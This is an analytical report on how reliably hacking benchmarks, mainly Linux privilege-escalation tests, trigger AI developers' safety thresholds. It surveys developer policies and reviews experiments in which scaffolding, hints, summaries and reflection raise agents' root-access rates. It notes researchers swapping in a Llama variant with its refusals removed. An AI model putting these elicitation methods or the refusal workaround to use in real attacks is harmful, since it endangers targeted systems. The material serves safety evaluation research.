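# Cyber benchmarks as triggers for AI developers' safety measures: how reliable are the results?

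## Capability thresholds, hacking benchmarks and the question of reliability

A capability threshold is the level at which a model's ability to help someone do great damage requires stronger safeguards under its developer's policy. The abilities these policies name most often are hacking, helping with biological weapons and automating AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or unauthorised action by a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting its weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

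To test whether a model has reached a hacking threshold, developers rely partly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In a typical one, a model tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. Many of these tasks involve privilege escalation, which means going from a limited account on a computer to one with more rights, typically the administrator's ("root" on Linux). The trigger is the finding that requires the developer to apply safeguards under its policy. A success rate from a laboratory exercise can therefore help determine who may use a model and on what terms, and it is not obvious that such rates are good enough for this purpose.

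### Where threshold policies came from

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team set it out in September 2023 in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer would state what level of AI ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. It would also name its tests for early signs of danger, say what it would do if a model's abilities exceeded what the protections could handle, including pausing, and let outsiders check that it kept these commitments.

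Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that same month. The company explained the need for it by comparing AI models to cars. If each new model of car might have a dangerous power that nobody had designed into it, such as a rocket boost, the car maker would have to keep checking for such powers and plan what to do if it found one. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) borrowed its structure from the safety levels of biological laboratories. More dangerous abilities put a model at a higher level, which required stricter measures. If the measures were not ready, the company would pause training or hold the model back.

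That first policy already used a pass rate as a trigger. The trigger concerned a model's ability to act on its own, gather resources and copy itself, and it came with five sample tasks, some of them hacking exercises. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, on the reasoning that a model with that success rate could probably be improved without much trouble. It met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work. Anthropic chose each of these numbers, and different choices could have given a different result for the same model.

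OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further measures, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), ends with a requirement that is important for benchmarks: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies.

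Legislators then adopted the idea. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the think tank AEI, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. It lets developers set those thresholds, and therefore largely choose the tests too.

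### From threat to safeguard

Developers with a threshold policy reason from a threat to a capability threshold, then to a test, and then to a safeguard. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes these steps for hacking. A developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might attack what, by which steps, and where attackers now get stuck. For example, a criminal with little training might try to shut down a hospital's network. The developer then works out what an AI model would need to be able to do to make that attack feasible, and sets this as the threshold. Most hacking thresholds describe a model that either gives people without expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks or carries out a whole attack without human help.

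A developer cannot measure either ability directly without attacking a real target, so it looks for tasks that require parts of the ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists privilege escalation among the strong indicators, along with finding a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to those who maintain the software), writing complex malware and attacking a well-defended target. If the combined evidence is strong enough, the developer applies the safeguards. A privilege-escalation score is therefore only indirect evidence of potential harm. It measures one component of an ability that matters in some attacks, and its relevance depends on someone's judgement about which abilities the threat requires and which tasks can stand in for them.

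### What happens in a test

The following run is invented but not unusual. An evaluator starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and plants one flaw in it: the administrator's password is in a file that any user can read. The evaluator then gives an account with no special rights to an agent, a language model set up to run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the instructions ("become root"), passes each command to the machine, returns the output and limits the run to sixty turns.

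The agent first checks what software the machine runs, which jobs start on a schedule and which files the account may open. Happe and Cito (2024), who present a benchmark of similar machines in *Got Root?*, remark that finding a way in takes far more time than using it. On turn 14 a long listing of files includes the one with the password, but the agent overlooks it and spends the next thirty turns on a scheduled job without success. By now the accumulated text exceeds the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. This scaffold handles that limit crudely, by dropping the oldest text, so the listing disappears. On turn 50 the agent thinks of stray passwords and starts listing files again, but it runs out of turns a few files short of the right one, and the evaluator records a failure.

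The same model would probably have gained root access to the same machine with eighty turns, a scaffold that kept notes, or a prompt with a checklist of common flaws. Evaluators use the term elicitation for efforts to get the best performance from a model through prompts, tools, computing power and further training. Elicitation matters because an attacker can do the same and has more time. Anthropic therefore wanted tests to use the best techniques it knew of, and wanted a person to read the records of failed attempts to check whether the set-up was at fault rather than the model. Its policy also warned that tests can miss an ability when a model has been trained to refuse.

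A single-machine benchmark is a set of machines, each with a known flaw, and the score is the share of machines on which the agent gains root access. Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions and cover more subjects, from cryptography to web security; the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry an attack through several steps, often across several machines. Ranges are the most realistic of these tests, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that they may have no defenders, which is a significant omission.

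### Three senses of "reliable"

People call a test reliable in several senses, and a benchmark can be reliable in one of them and quite unreliable in another.

One sense of reliability is repeatability, meaning that the same test gives the same result when someone repeats it. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a few commands. In another run, the agent above might have noticed the password on turn 14. The test machines also have to stay the same. Happe and Cito decided against using the online practice machines that hacking-training companies offer, partly because these change or degrade over time, which makes results impossible to reproduce. More runs and proper error margins help account for chance, but benchmark makers have not usually supplied them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model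 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts in *Measuring what Matters*. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Robustness is a separate issue: whether a result holds under a different scaffold, budget or evaluator. Evaluators have no standard way of equipping an agent, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes it hard to compare results across developers. Some variation in scores is appropriate, because an agent with more turns can do more and a good test should reflect that. Variation becomes a problem when a model's position above or below the threshold depends on a setting that the policy does not fix and an attacker can change.

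The remaining sense of reliability is validity, or whether the result tracks the harm that the policy is about. Bean and colleagues use the term "construct validity" for measures that represent what matters about the thing under study. They found weaknesses across the benchmarks they reviewed in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored them. Measurement specialists often use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean something close to repeatability. *EvalSafetyGap* uses this narrower sense when it calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

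A benchmark can give highly repeatable results that still depend on how the evaluator sets up the test. Suppose a benchmark has twenty machines, and a policy under which sixteen successes trigger safeguards. One evaluator runs a model five times and gets 12, 13, 12, 12 and 13, so the safeguards are not triggered. A second evaluator tests the same model with a scaffold that keeps notes and with twice as many turns, and gets 18, which triggers them.

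Suppose further that all twenty flaws are passwords left in readable files. The score of 18 then shows that the model searches files patiently. But the policy is meant to address break-ins at well-defended companies, where administrators have mostly removed such passwords and the model fails. Meanwhile, a rival model that scores 9 is good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Running the benchmark another hundred times would make the scores more precise, but it would not help show which of the two models needs safeguards.

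### Why a trigger needs more than a leaderboard

A leaderboard only has to rank models in the right order. If a weak scaffold lowers every model's score by five machines out of twenty, the ranking stays the same, and readers can still identify the most capable model. A trigger compares a single model's score with a fixed threshold, so the same error can leave every model below a threshold it should have reached.

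If a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer releases the model without the safeguards its own policy requires. A false alarm leads the developer to restrict a harmless model, and some of the people denied access will be defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them. METR wrote in 2023 that good policies need tests that catch early warnings without constantly sounding false alarms, and that it was not sure anyone would manage to build them.

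Anthropic tried to err on the side of false alarms. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and it meant its tests to trigger about a sixfold increase before the real danger. If an alarm proved premature, the company would build new tests and revise its policy before it resumed training. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had indicated, the company would stop supplying new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. Such a buffer makes some error tolerable, but relying on it requires knowing roughly how large the error is and how far below the danger the tests actually trigger.

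When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that the levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It applied the safeguards as a precaution. For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base decisions on several tests together, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive, but it admits that nobody yet knows which combination would be.

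Under these policies, the developer usually weighs the evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy: crossing a higher threshold would have brought very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. That incentive has little room to affect the decision when a test result is clear, but much more when the result depends on the scaffold and the budget, both of which the developer chooses.

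## What the developers' policies say triggers safeguards

The large developers' policies do not set a benchmark score that triggers safeguards against hacking. The Frontier Model Forum collected the hacking thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026, and none contained a number. The thresholds instead describe the real-world effects a model could have, and the companies use benchmark scores later to help decide whether a model fits the description.

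### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two hacking thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now stop attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have patched the software and closed the usual ways in), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Critical is a much higher threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if, with no human involved, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can work out a new strategy against a hardened target and carry out the whole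 attack.

Several terms in these definitions have no stated threshold. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", or when a target counts as only "reasonably" hardened. However, a practice machine with the administrator's password in a readable file is clearly not hardened.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets a single hacking threshold, Cyber uplift level 1. Uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. A model reaches this level when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The company sets such levels by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. For a model at this level, the company recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It will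 release the model externally only after reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The companies measure uplift against different baselines. Google DeepMind compares an attacker who has the model with one who has no generative AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could well include a rival's model. Under that wording, a model might fall below the threshold because a competitor had already released something similar. Google DeepMind considers rival models only later, when it decides whether its safeguards are strong enough.

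The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no row for hacking. Its rows cover two grades of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026. The Frontier Model Forum gives a hacking threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but it took this from a version that Anthropic replaced eleven days after the Forum's report came out.

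Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold that a hacking score could cross. The company assesses hacking under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and which sorts models into tiers by ability. Anthropic describes the framework as its means of complying with California's SB 53 and other rules, and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice. In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) also listed offensive cyber operations among four catastrophic risks that developers would have to test for.

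Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes rather than abilities. One outcome is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with patched software and multi-factor logins, which is closer to something an evaluator could build and test than anything in the other policies. Microsoft has four levels, which depend partly on whom the model helps. Its Critical level covers both enabling a low-skilled person to exploit major vulnerabilities and enabling an expert team to defeat hardened targets. Most companies concentrate on unskilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm.

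These thresholds all describe real-world effects, and benchmarks are better proxies for some of them than for others. A benchmark in which an agent works alone bears fairly directly on thresholds about automated attacks, but much less directly on uplift, which is the difference between what people achieve with the model and without it. A model that fails to gain root access on its own might still greatly help a person who can notice when it is taking the wrong approach. To measure uplift, evaluators need a controlled trial in which some participants get the model and others get a search engine.

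### Cut-offs, warning scores and judgement

A policy can use a score in three ways. It can set a numeric cut-off, specifying the test, the result and the consequence, so that nobody has to deliberate. It can set a warning score, above which the developer must look more closely. Or it can call for an overall judgement, in which senior people weigh the score along with everything else they know.

Anthropic's first policy had a numeric cut-off, half of five tasks, though not for hacking as such. xAI, the developer of Grok, later set a numeric limit for deployment in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the version that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers. Under that limit, the system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons, though the company may have changed the figure since. The limit measures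 how often a model answers such queries rather than how capable it is, so a highly capable model can meet it by refusing nearly all of them. It can therefore show whether safeguards work, but not whether a model needs them.

The nearest thing to a numeric cut-off for hacking is in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary company. Real developers may copy it, but METR stresses that it does not necessarily reflect its own view of an ideal policy. In the August 2025 text, the hacking threshold is a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. METR defines this as a model that, with good elicitation, solves challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would keep most malicious attackers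 from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities.

METR's sentence specifies the pass mark and the length of the tasks but not the mix of task types, so whoever assembles the set can decide whether some models trigger the safeguards. Suppose a model solves 70% of eight-hour web challenges and 20% of eight-hour cryptography challenges. On a set with four web challenges for every cryptography one, it scores 60% and triggers the safeguards. With the proportions reversed, it scores 30% and does not.

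Google DeepMind sets warning scores, which it calls alert thresholds, below the capability threshold to flag models that might cross it before the next full assessment. It bases these scores on test results, expert assessments or other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the capability threshold and draws up a response plan. In most cases the plan will centre on safeguards, but if the model is far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of changing the alert threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar device, the indicator threshold, a level of test performance that the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

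A falsely high warning score creates unnecessary work for the developer, but a falsely low one is worse because nobody investigates further. This matters particularly for updated versions of a model that the developer has already assessed. Google DeepMind may decide whether an update needs another full assessment by running a lighter set of tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the threshold. A low benchmark score can therefore be enough by itself to end the inquiry without a full assessment.

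People nearly always make the final decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in the company's governance, if a major part of the argument is that rivals' models make the added risk small. Google DeepMind leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI relied on both internal evaluations and expert assessments when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra.

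When a developer decides whether to trigger safeguards by overall judgement, the damage from an unreliable score depends on how much weight people give it. Outsiders seldom know that weight, because companies publish scores far more readily than they disclose how much each one counted.

### What the industry body advises

The Frontier Model Forum's report is the fullest public account of how developers think they should set and judge hacking thresholds. It comes from discussions among the companies affected by the results, which is a reason to trust its admissions of difficulty a little more than its reassurances.

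The Forum compares four quantities that a developer could use to set thresholds. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. Everyone cares about risk, meaning likelihood and severity, but nobody can estimate it dependably. Outcomes tie a threshold directly to harm, but developers have to define and test realistic scenarios. Ability falls somewhere in between, and most companies have chosen it. The Forum suggests using compute to decide which models deserve attention, then running benchmarks on the new model and a reference model to see whether the new one is materially more capable.

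Benchmark results can be less accurate when they are used to compare a model with its predecessor than when they are checked against a cut-off. If the evaluator tests both models with the same mediocre scaffold, both will score below their ability, but the comparison may still be valid. However, the comparison can only show that the new model is more dangerous than its predecessor, so someone must already have established how dangerous the predecessor was.

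The Forum concedes that companies have not agreed on what makes uplift "significant" or what counts as "state of the art" security, and it would like them to. It recommends that they record which test is relevant to which threat. It describes developers testing before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again as close to release as possible, because late training can change what a model is able to do. For a capability threshold, the score before safeguards is the relevant one, since refusals can hide an ability.

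The Forum counts privilege escalation as a strong indicator if the model performs "significantly better than other available baseline resources". A success rate alone cannot show this. Free scripts that search a machine for common misconfigurations have existed for years. An agent that gains root access on 15 of 20 machines has added very little if a beginner with one of those scripts manages 14, but a great deal if the beginner manages 3. To measure the difference, an evaluator has to test the beginner, or at least the script, on the same machines. The Forum's example of escalation, moving laterally within a system, is also a broader skill than becoming administrator of one isolated computer.

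The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that it found in its members' publications, though it says the list is incomplete. None focuses on privilege escalation. The two most common, each used by three companies, are Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in ordinary software. Skill at repairing software is probably related to skill at attacking it, but a developer who cites SWE-bench Verified as evidence about hacking ability is relying on that relation.

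### Arguing that a model is not able to do harm

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows where such evidence would fit in the argument a developer could make that a model lacks the abilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer keeps splitting this main claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it, and explains how the claims at each level support the one above.

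1. The developer describes a risk model: who might cause the harm, and by what route. Here, a criminal with little training has bought the login of one hospital employee and wants to use an AI model to take over the hospital's network.
2. From the risk model it derives a proxy task, something testable that stands in for a difficult part of the route. The employee's account has few rights and the criminal needs more, so the developer chooses privilege escalation on a set of practice machines.
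3. It defines the test setting: whether the agent works alone or with a person, which tools it has, how many turns and how many attempts.
4. It connects the results to the claims above. The agent gains root access on 3 machines out of 20, and the developer argues that the model could not give this criminal what he needs.

Privilege escalation is the proxy task in step 2, and the score comes in at step 4. Drawing conclusions about the hospital from the score requires several assumptions, none of which the score can support.

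The step must be one the criminal cannot skip. If he can buy an administrator's login instead, or if ordinary staff can open the files he wants to encrypt, the model's failure at escalation does not prevent the attack. The practice machines must also be no better secured than the hospital's own computers, because a model that fails on twenty well-hardened machines may still succeed against a hospital with ten-year-old software. A single benchmark will rarely be enough both to show that a model is harmless, which requires tasks easy enough for failure to be informative, and to show that it has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which requires hardened ones.

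The evaluator must also try at least as hard as the criminal would. Google DeepMind accepts that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting abilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations have to be conservative. And a score of 3 out of 20 must count as inability, which is doubtful if the attacker doesn't care which hospital he hits. If hospital networks resembled the practice machines and each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty hospitals would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.85²⁰).

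The argument also works in only one direction. If the harm requires the ability, and a model with the ability would pass the test, then a model that fails the test cannot do the harm. A model that passes may be harmless or dangerous, but the developer can no longer use this argument to show that it is safe. That is why companies so often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, rather than that it has. *Safety case template for frontier AI* presents the whole scheme as a proof of concept, with uncertainties remaining about the specifics.

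### Whether to fix a number

Fixed numbers are attractive to people outside the company. If a policy specified forty tasks, a scaffold, a budget and a pass mark, a regulator with access to the model could repeat the test, and customers would know in advance what result would restrict their access. The company could not change the pass mark after seeing the score. The EU's code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute compares with the developers' policies, points in this direction. It commits its signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and to explaining how these guide their decisions.

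Anthropic tried specifying its tests in advance but gave this up in 2024. It found that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be triggered well below the level of ability that was of concern, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A review of the first policy's first year also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had made much difference, but whether a model reaches a pass mark depends partly on how well testers draw out its abilities. Anthropic has also had trouble putting numbers into the threshold itself. For automated research, it now refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, a definition it revised in April and July 2026 and admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

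A supporter of fixed numbers can reply that these problems don't require abandoning them. A policy could specify the elicitation method along with the score, and the developer could replace the test on a published schedule. That would address the complaint about ageing tests, but it would not help with a danger that nobody thought to test for.

Human judgement handles flawed test results better than a fixed score threshold does. People can read the record of a failed run and see that the tools broke, discount a benchmark whose solutions were in the training data, and take account of attacks that criminals have already carried out with earlier models. As long as the tests are crude, it would be strange to forbid a developer from using other evidence.

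Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's judgement is sound or merely convenient. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that subjectivity may make it hard to compare standards across companies, and Anthropic says that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its remedy is to have outside experts with no financial interest in the company review its risk reports and publish their views. Anthropic must obtain such a review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, so a hacking result does not by itself create the obligation.

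Warning scores combine a fixed number with human judgment about what it means. They still need a buffer of the right size. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right size with confidence. Google DeepMind may change its alert thresholds if progress is so fast that its buffer no longer seems adequate, but its framework gives no figure for the buffer or for the hacking score that would trigger an alert.

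## Experiments on a fixed set of machines open to privilege escalation

To find out how much of a hacking score comes from the model and how much from the set-up, researchers have to keep the test machines the same while they change other things. Since 2023, Happe and Cito of TU Wien, with various colleagues, have varied the model, its training and the scaffold on one small benchmark for Linux privilege escalation. Success rates on essentially the same twelve machines have ranged from zero to 100%.

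### The machines and the check

Happe and Cito built the benchmark because they found none that met their requirements. Every machine had to be a Linux system on which the attacker already holds an ordinary account, and had to contain exactly one vulnerability. Practice machines from hacking courses typically contain several, so success on one of them is weak evidence of which kinds of flaw the attacker can handle. The set had to run offline on the evaluator's own hardware, partly because some jurisdictions prohibit running attack tools over public networks, even against servers the evaluator owns. The code had to be open source so that others could inspect it and add machines.

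All the flaws are mistakes in configuration. On three of the twelve machines, an ordinary user can start some program with the administrator's rights. On six, the administrator has left a password or login key exposed, reused a password or chosen one that is easy to guess. Two machines have a scheduled job that runs as administrator but depends on files an ordinary user can change. On the last machine, the user belongs to a group with too much power over containers, the isolated environments in which a machine runs some of its software.

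Happe and Cito left out flaws tied to particular software versions. They also left out flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because existing tools already cover them and attacks on them often make a machine unstable. A later benchmark, ExploitGym, does include Linux kernel tasks. Two professional testers thought the selection representative of typical capture-the-flag challenges, but this is a modest endorsement because other researchers have called such challenges "toy problems". In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2025) reply that professionals spend most of their time on exactly these problems. The testers they interviewed use known vulnerabilities and insecure configurations, and said they would never look for a zero-day to escalate privileges because they don't have the time. This is a fair defence of the benchmark as a sample of ordinary break-ins, but it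 gives little support for applying the results to OpenAI's thresholds, which refer to hardened targets.

Each run uses a fresh virtual machine, which a script destroys afterwards so that nothing carries over to the next run. The scaffold, a program called hackingBuddyGPT, lets the model either run a command or test whether a user name and password work. Each action and its output make up one round. The run ends when the agent becomes administrator or reaches the round limit.

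In these experiments, an agent succeeds if it gets an administrator's session or a working administrator's password. Evaluators can check this directly on the machine, without grading the agent's work. Few tests of dangerous abilities have such a clear measure of success.

Even this fixed set has changed a little. Happe and Cito listed thirteen machines in 2024, four of them with scheduled jobs. After an update to the Linux version they used, ordinary users could no longer read the administrator's schedule, so the researchers had to supply documentation about the jobs. The later studies use twelve machines, including two with scheduled jobs and a new one with a password in a configuration file. An evaluator who wants to compare scores over several years has to keep both the software and the flaws unchanged.

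### Six scores for one model

Happe and colleagues first posted their experiments with hackingBuddyGPT in 2023. A journal accepted the final version in October 2025 and published it in 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). These models are long out of date and their scores are only of historical interest, but the differences between set-ups still show how much a score can change while the weights stay the same.

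In the basic set-up the agent had 60 rounds, and the scaffold kept about 8,000 tokens of the transcript (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text). GPT-4-Turbo became administrator on 4 of the 12 machines, the larger Llama on 3, GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2 and the smaller Llama on none. The researchers then gave GPT-4-Turbo other kinds of memory and help:

| Set-up for GPT-4-Turbo | Machines solved, of 12 |
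|---|---|
| Transcript of up to 8,000 tokens | 4 |
| The same, with hints drawn from a scanning script | 5 |
| The same, with one hand-written hint per machine | 8 |
| The model's own summary in place of the transcript | 8 |
| Transcript of up to 128,000 tokens and 120 rounds | 8 |
| Summary and hand-written hint | 10 |

Anthropic's first policy set its pass mark for autonomy at half of the tasks. With the same pass mark on these machines, GPT-4-Turbo would have triggered safeguards in four of the six set-ups.

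The summary was an early form of compaction, which means shortening the record of earlier work so that an agent can continue beyond the limit of its context window. After each command, the model rewrote a short list of what it knew about the machine, and it saw this list instead of the transcript at the next step. With the summary, GPT-4-Turbo's score doubled, GPT-3.5-Turbo's did not change, and the larger Llama did worse. Happe and colleagues read the records and found that GPT-4-Turbo had listed attacks worth trying as well as facts. They attributed its gain to this reflection. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the best scaffold for one model is also the best for another.

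The improvement with the longer transcript is harder to explain, because the researchers raised the round limit at the same time. Seven of the eight successes came within the first 60 rounds, so the extra rounds can account for only one of the four additional machines. The longer transcript probably helped with the others, but some of the improvement may have been luck. The published table gives one outcome per machine in each set-up, and with only twelve machines the error margins are wide.

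The human comparison is also weaker evidence than its percentage suggests. One professional with seven years' experience solved 9 of the 12 machines (75%), and 11 with hints. The tester had about five minutes per machine and, on one of them, recognised a password from an earlier machine. GPT-4-Turbo's best scores are therefore close to those of one tester with little time. Two automated attack tools solved 2 and 1 of the same machines.

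GPT-4-Turbo clearly beat those tools. But the study did not include a beginner using a scanning script, so the results cannot show how much uplift the model would have given.

Failed runs show that a score can depend heavily on trivial matters. GPT-3.5-Turbo several times printed a file containing the administrator's password, and even searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. On one of the machines with a scheduled job, GPT-4-Turbo changed the job correctly but looked for the result before the job had run. It then spent its last 35 rounds on other ideas without checking again.

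The smaller Llama mostly failed at a more basic level, by calling actions that did not exist. Only 30% of its replies followed the required format. The researchers added a simple correction to the scaffold that guessed which action the model had meant, which raised the share of usable replies to 62%. The model still solved nothing without hints, but a slightly more capable model might well have failed with the strict scaffold and succeeded with the lenient one.

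### Better scores from the same small models

Small models matter for safeguards because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. In earlier tests, these models had seemed close to harmless. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) investigates why they did so badly and whether better scaffolding would help.

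Records of the runs revealed six failure modes in the small models. The models wrote long chains of commands that did not work, called actions that the scaffold did not support, explored in no particular order, and repeated the same few commands. They also overlooked useful information in the output and lacked knowledge of some attack techniques, even when asked about them directly.

Probst and colleagues tried five remedies already familiar from other uses of language models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it picks a command. Retrieval supplies passages from two public reference works on privilege escalation. A checklist in the prompt covers common weaknesses and how to look for them. History compression keeps every past command but only the latest output. Reflective analysis requires the model to analyse the latest output in writing before it chooses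 its next step.

Each model had three runs per machine, with 40 rounds per run. In the table below, "hints" are the benchmark's hand-written hints, which Probst and colleagues call "guidance".

| Model | Basic scaffold | With hints | With the five techniques | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
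| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | not reported | not reported |

Two models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card went from escalating privileges on one machine to doing so on eight, without any change to their weights. The hints and the techniques each helped them little on their own. Qwen2.5 often found the part of the system that a hint referred to but lacked the knowledge to exploit it, which the techniques supplied. Probst and colleagues conclude that the low scores had reflected poor scaffolding rather than a limit of the models.

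The paper also reports that the small models matched GPT-4o. The percentages did match, but the small models had all five techniques and GPT-4o had the basic scaffold, so the comparison shows how good the techniques are, not how the models compare. Although WhiteRabbitNeo's makers had specialised it in cybersecurity, with all five techniques it scored below two general models of about the same size.

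Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the requests in this experiment, so the researchers replaced it with a publicly available version modified to remove the refusals. This is a realistic way to test a model whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can make the same substitution in minutes.

Probst and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with hints in every distinct combination of the five techniques to find out which helped most. Reflective analysis alone raised the score from 17% to 50%, and all ten of the best combinations included it. History compression alone also reached 50%, and chain-of-thought prompting 42%, while the checklist alone did not change the score. Reflective analysis, chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval together reached 67%, the same as all five. The ranking is based on a single model and on differences of one or two machines. Still, the main result,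 that the agents gained most when they had to analyze what they had just read, agrees with what Happe and colleagues had seen in GPT-4-Turbo.

The percentages are higher than they would be under a stricter count, because a machine counted as solved if any of the three runs succeeded. This measure is known as pass@3 (in general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds). In its best combination, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8 of 12 machines, but it solved three of those in only one of the three runs, and it succeeded in fewer than half of its 36 attempts overall. Something like the higher figure suits an attacker who can try as often as he likes, while the lower one suits an attacker whom a failed attempt would expose. If a developer states a pass mark without saying how many attempts it allows, most of the decision about what counts as passing is still open.

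### What a hint gives away

Happe and Cito wrote a hint for each machine to imitate the checklists that professional testers work through. Most hints name only a class of weakness, such as the possibility that the administrator is reusing a password. But the hint for the container machine states that the user is allowed to control containers, and one for a scheduled job gives the exact location of the vulnerable file and says that the system runs it as administrator.

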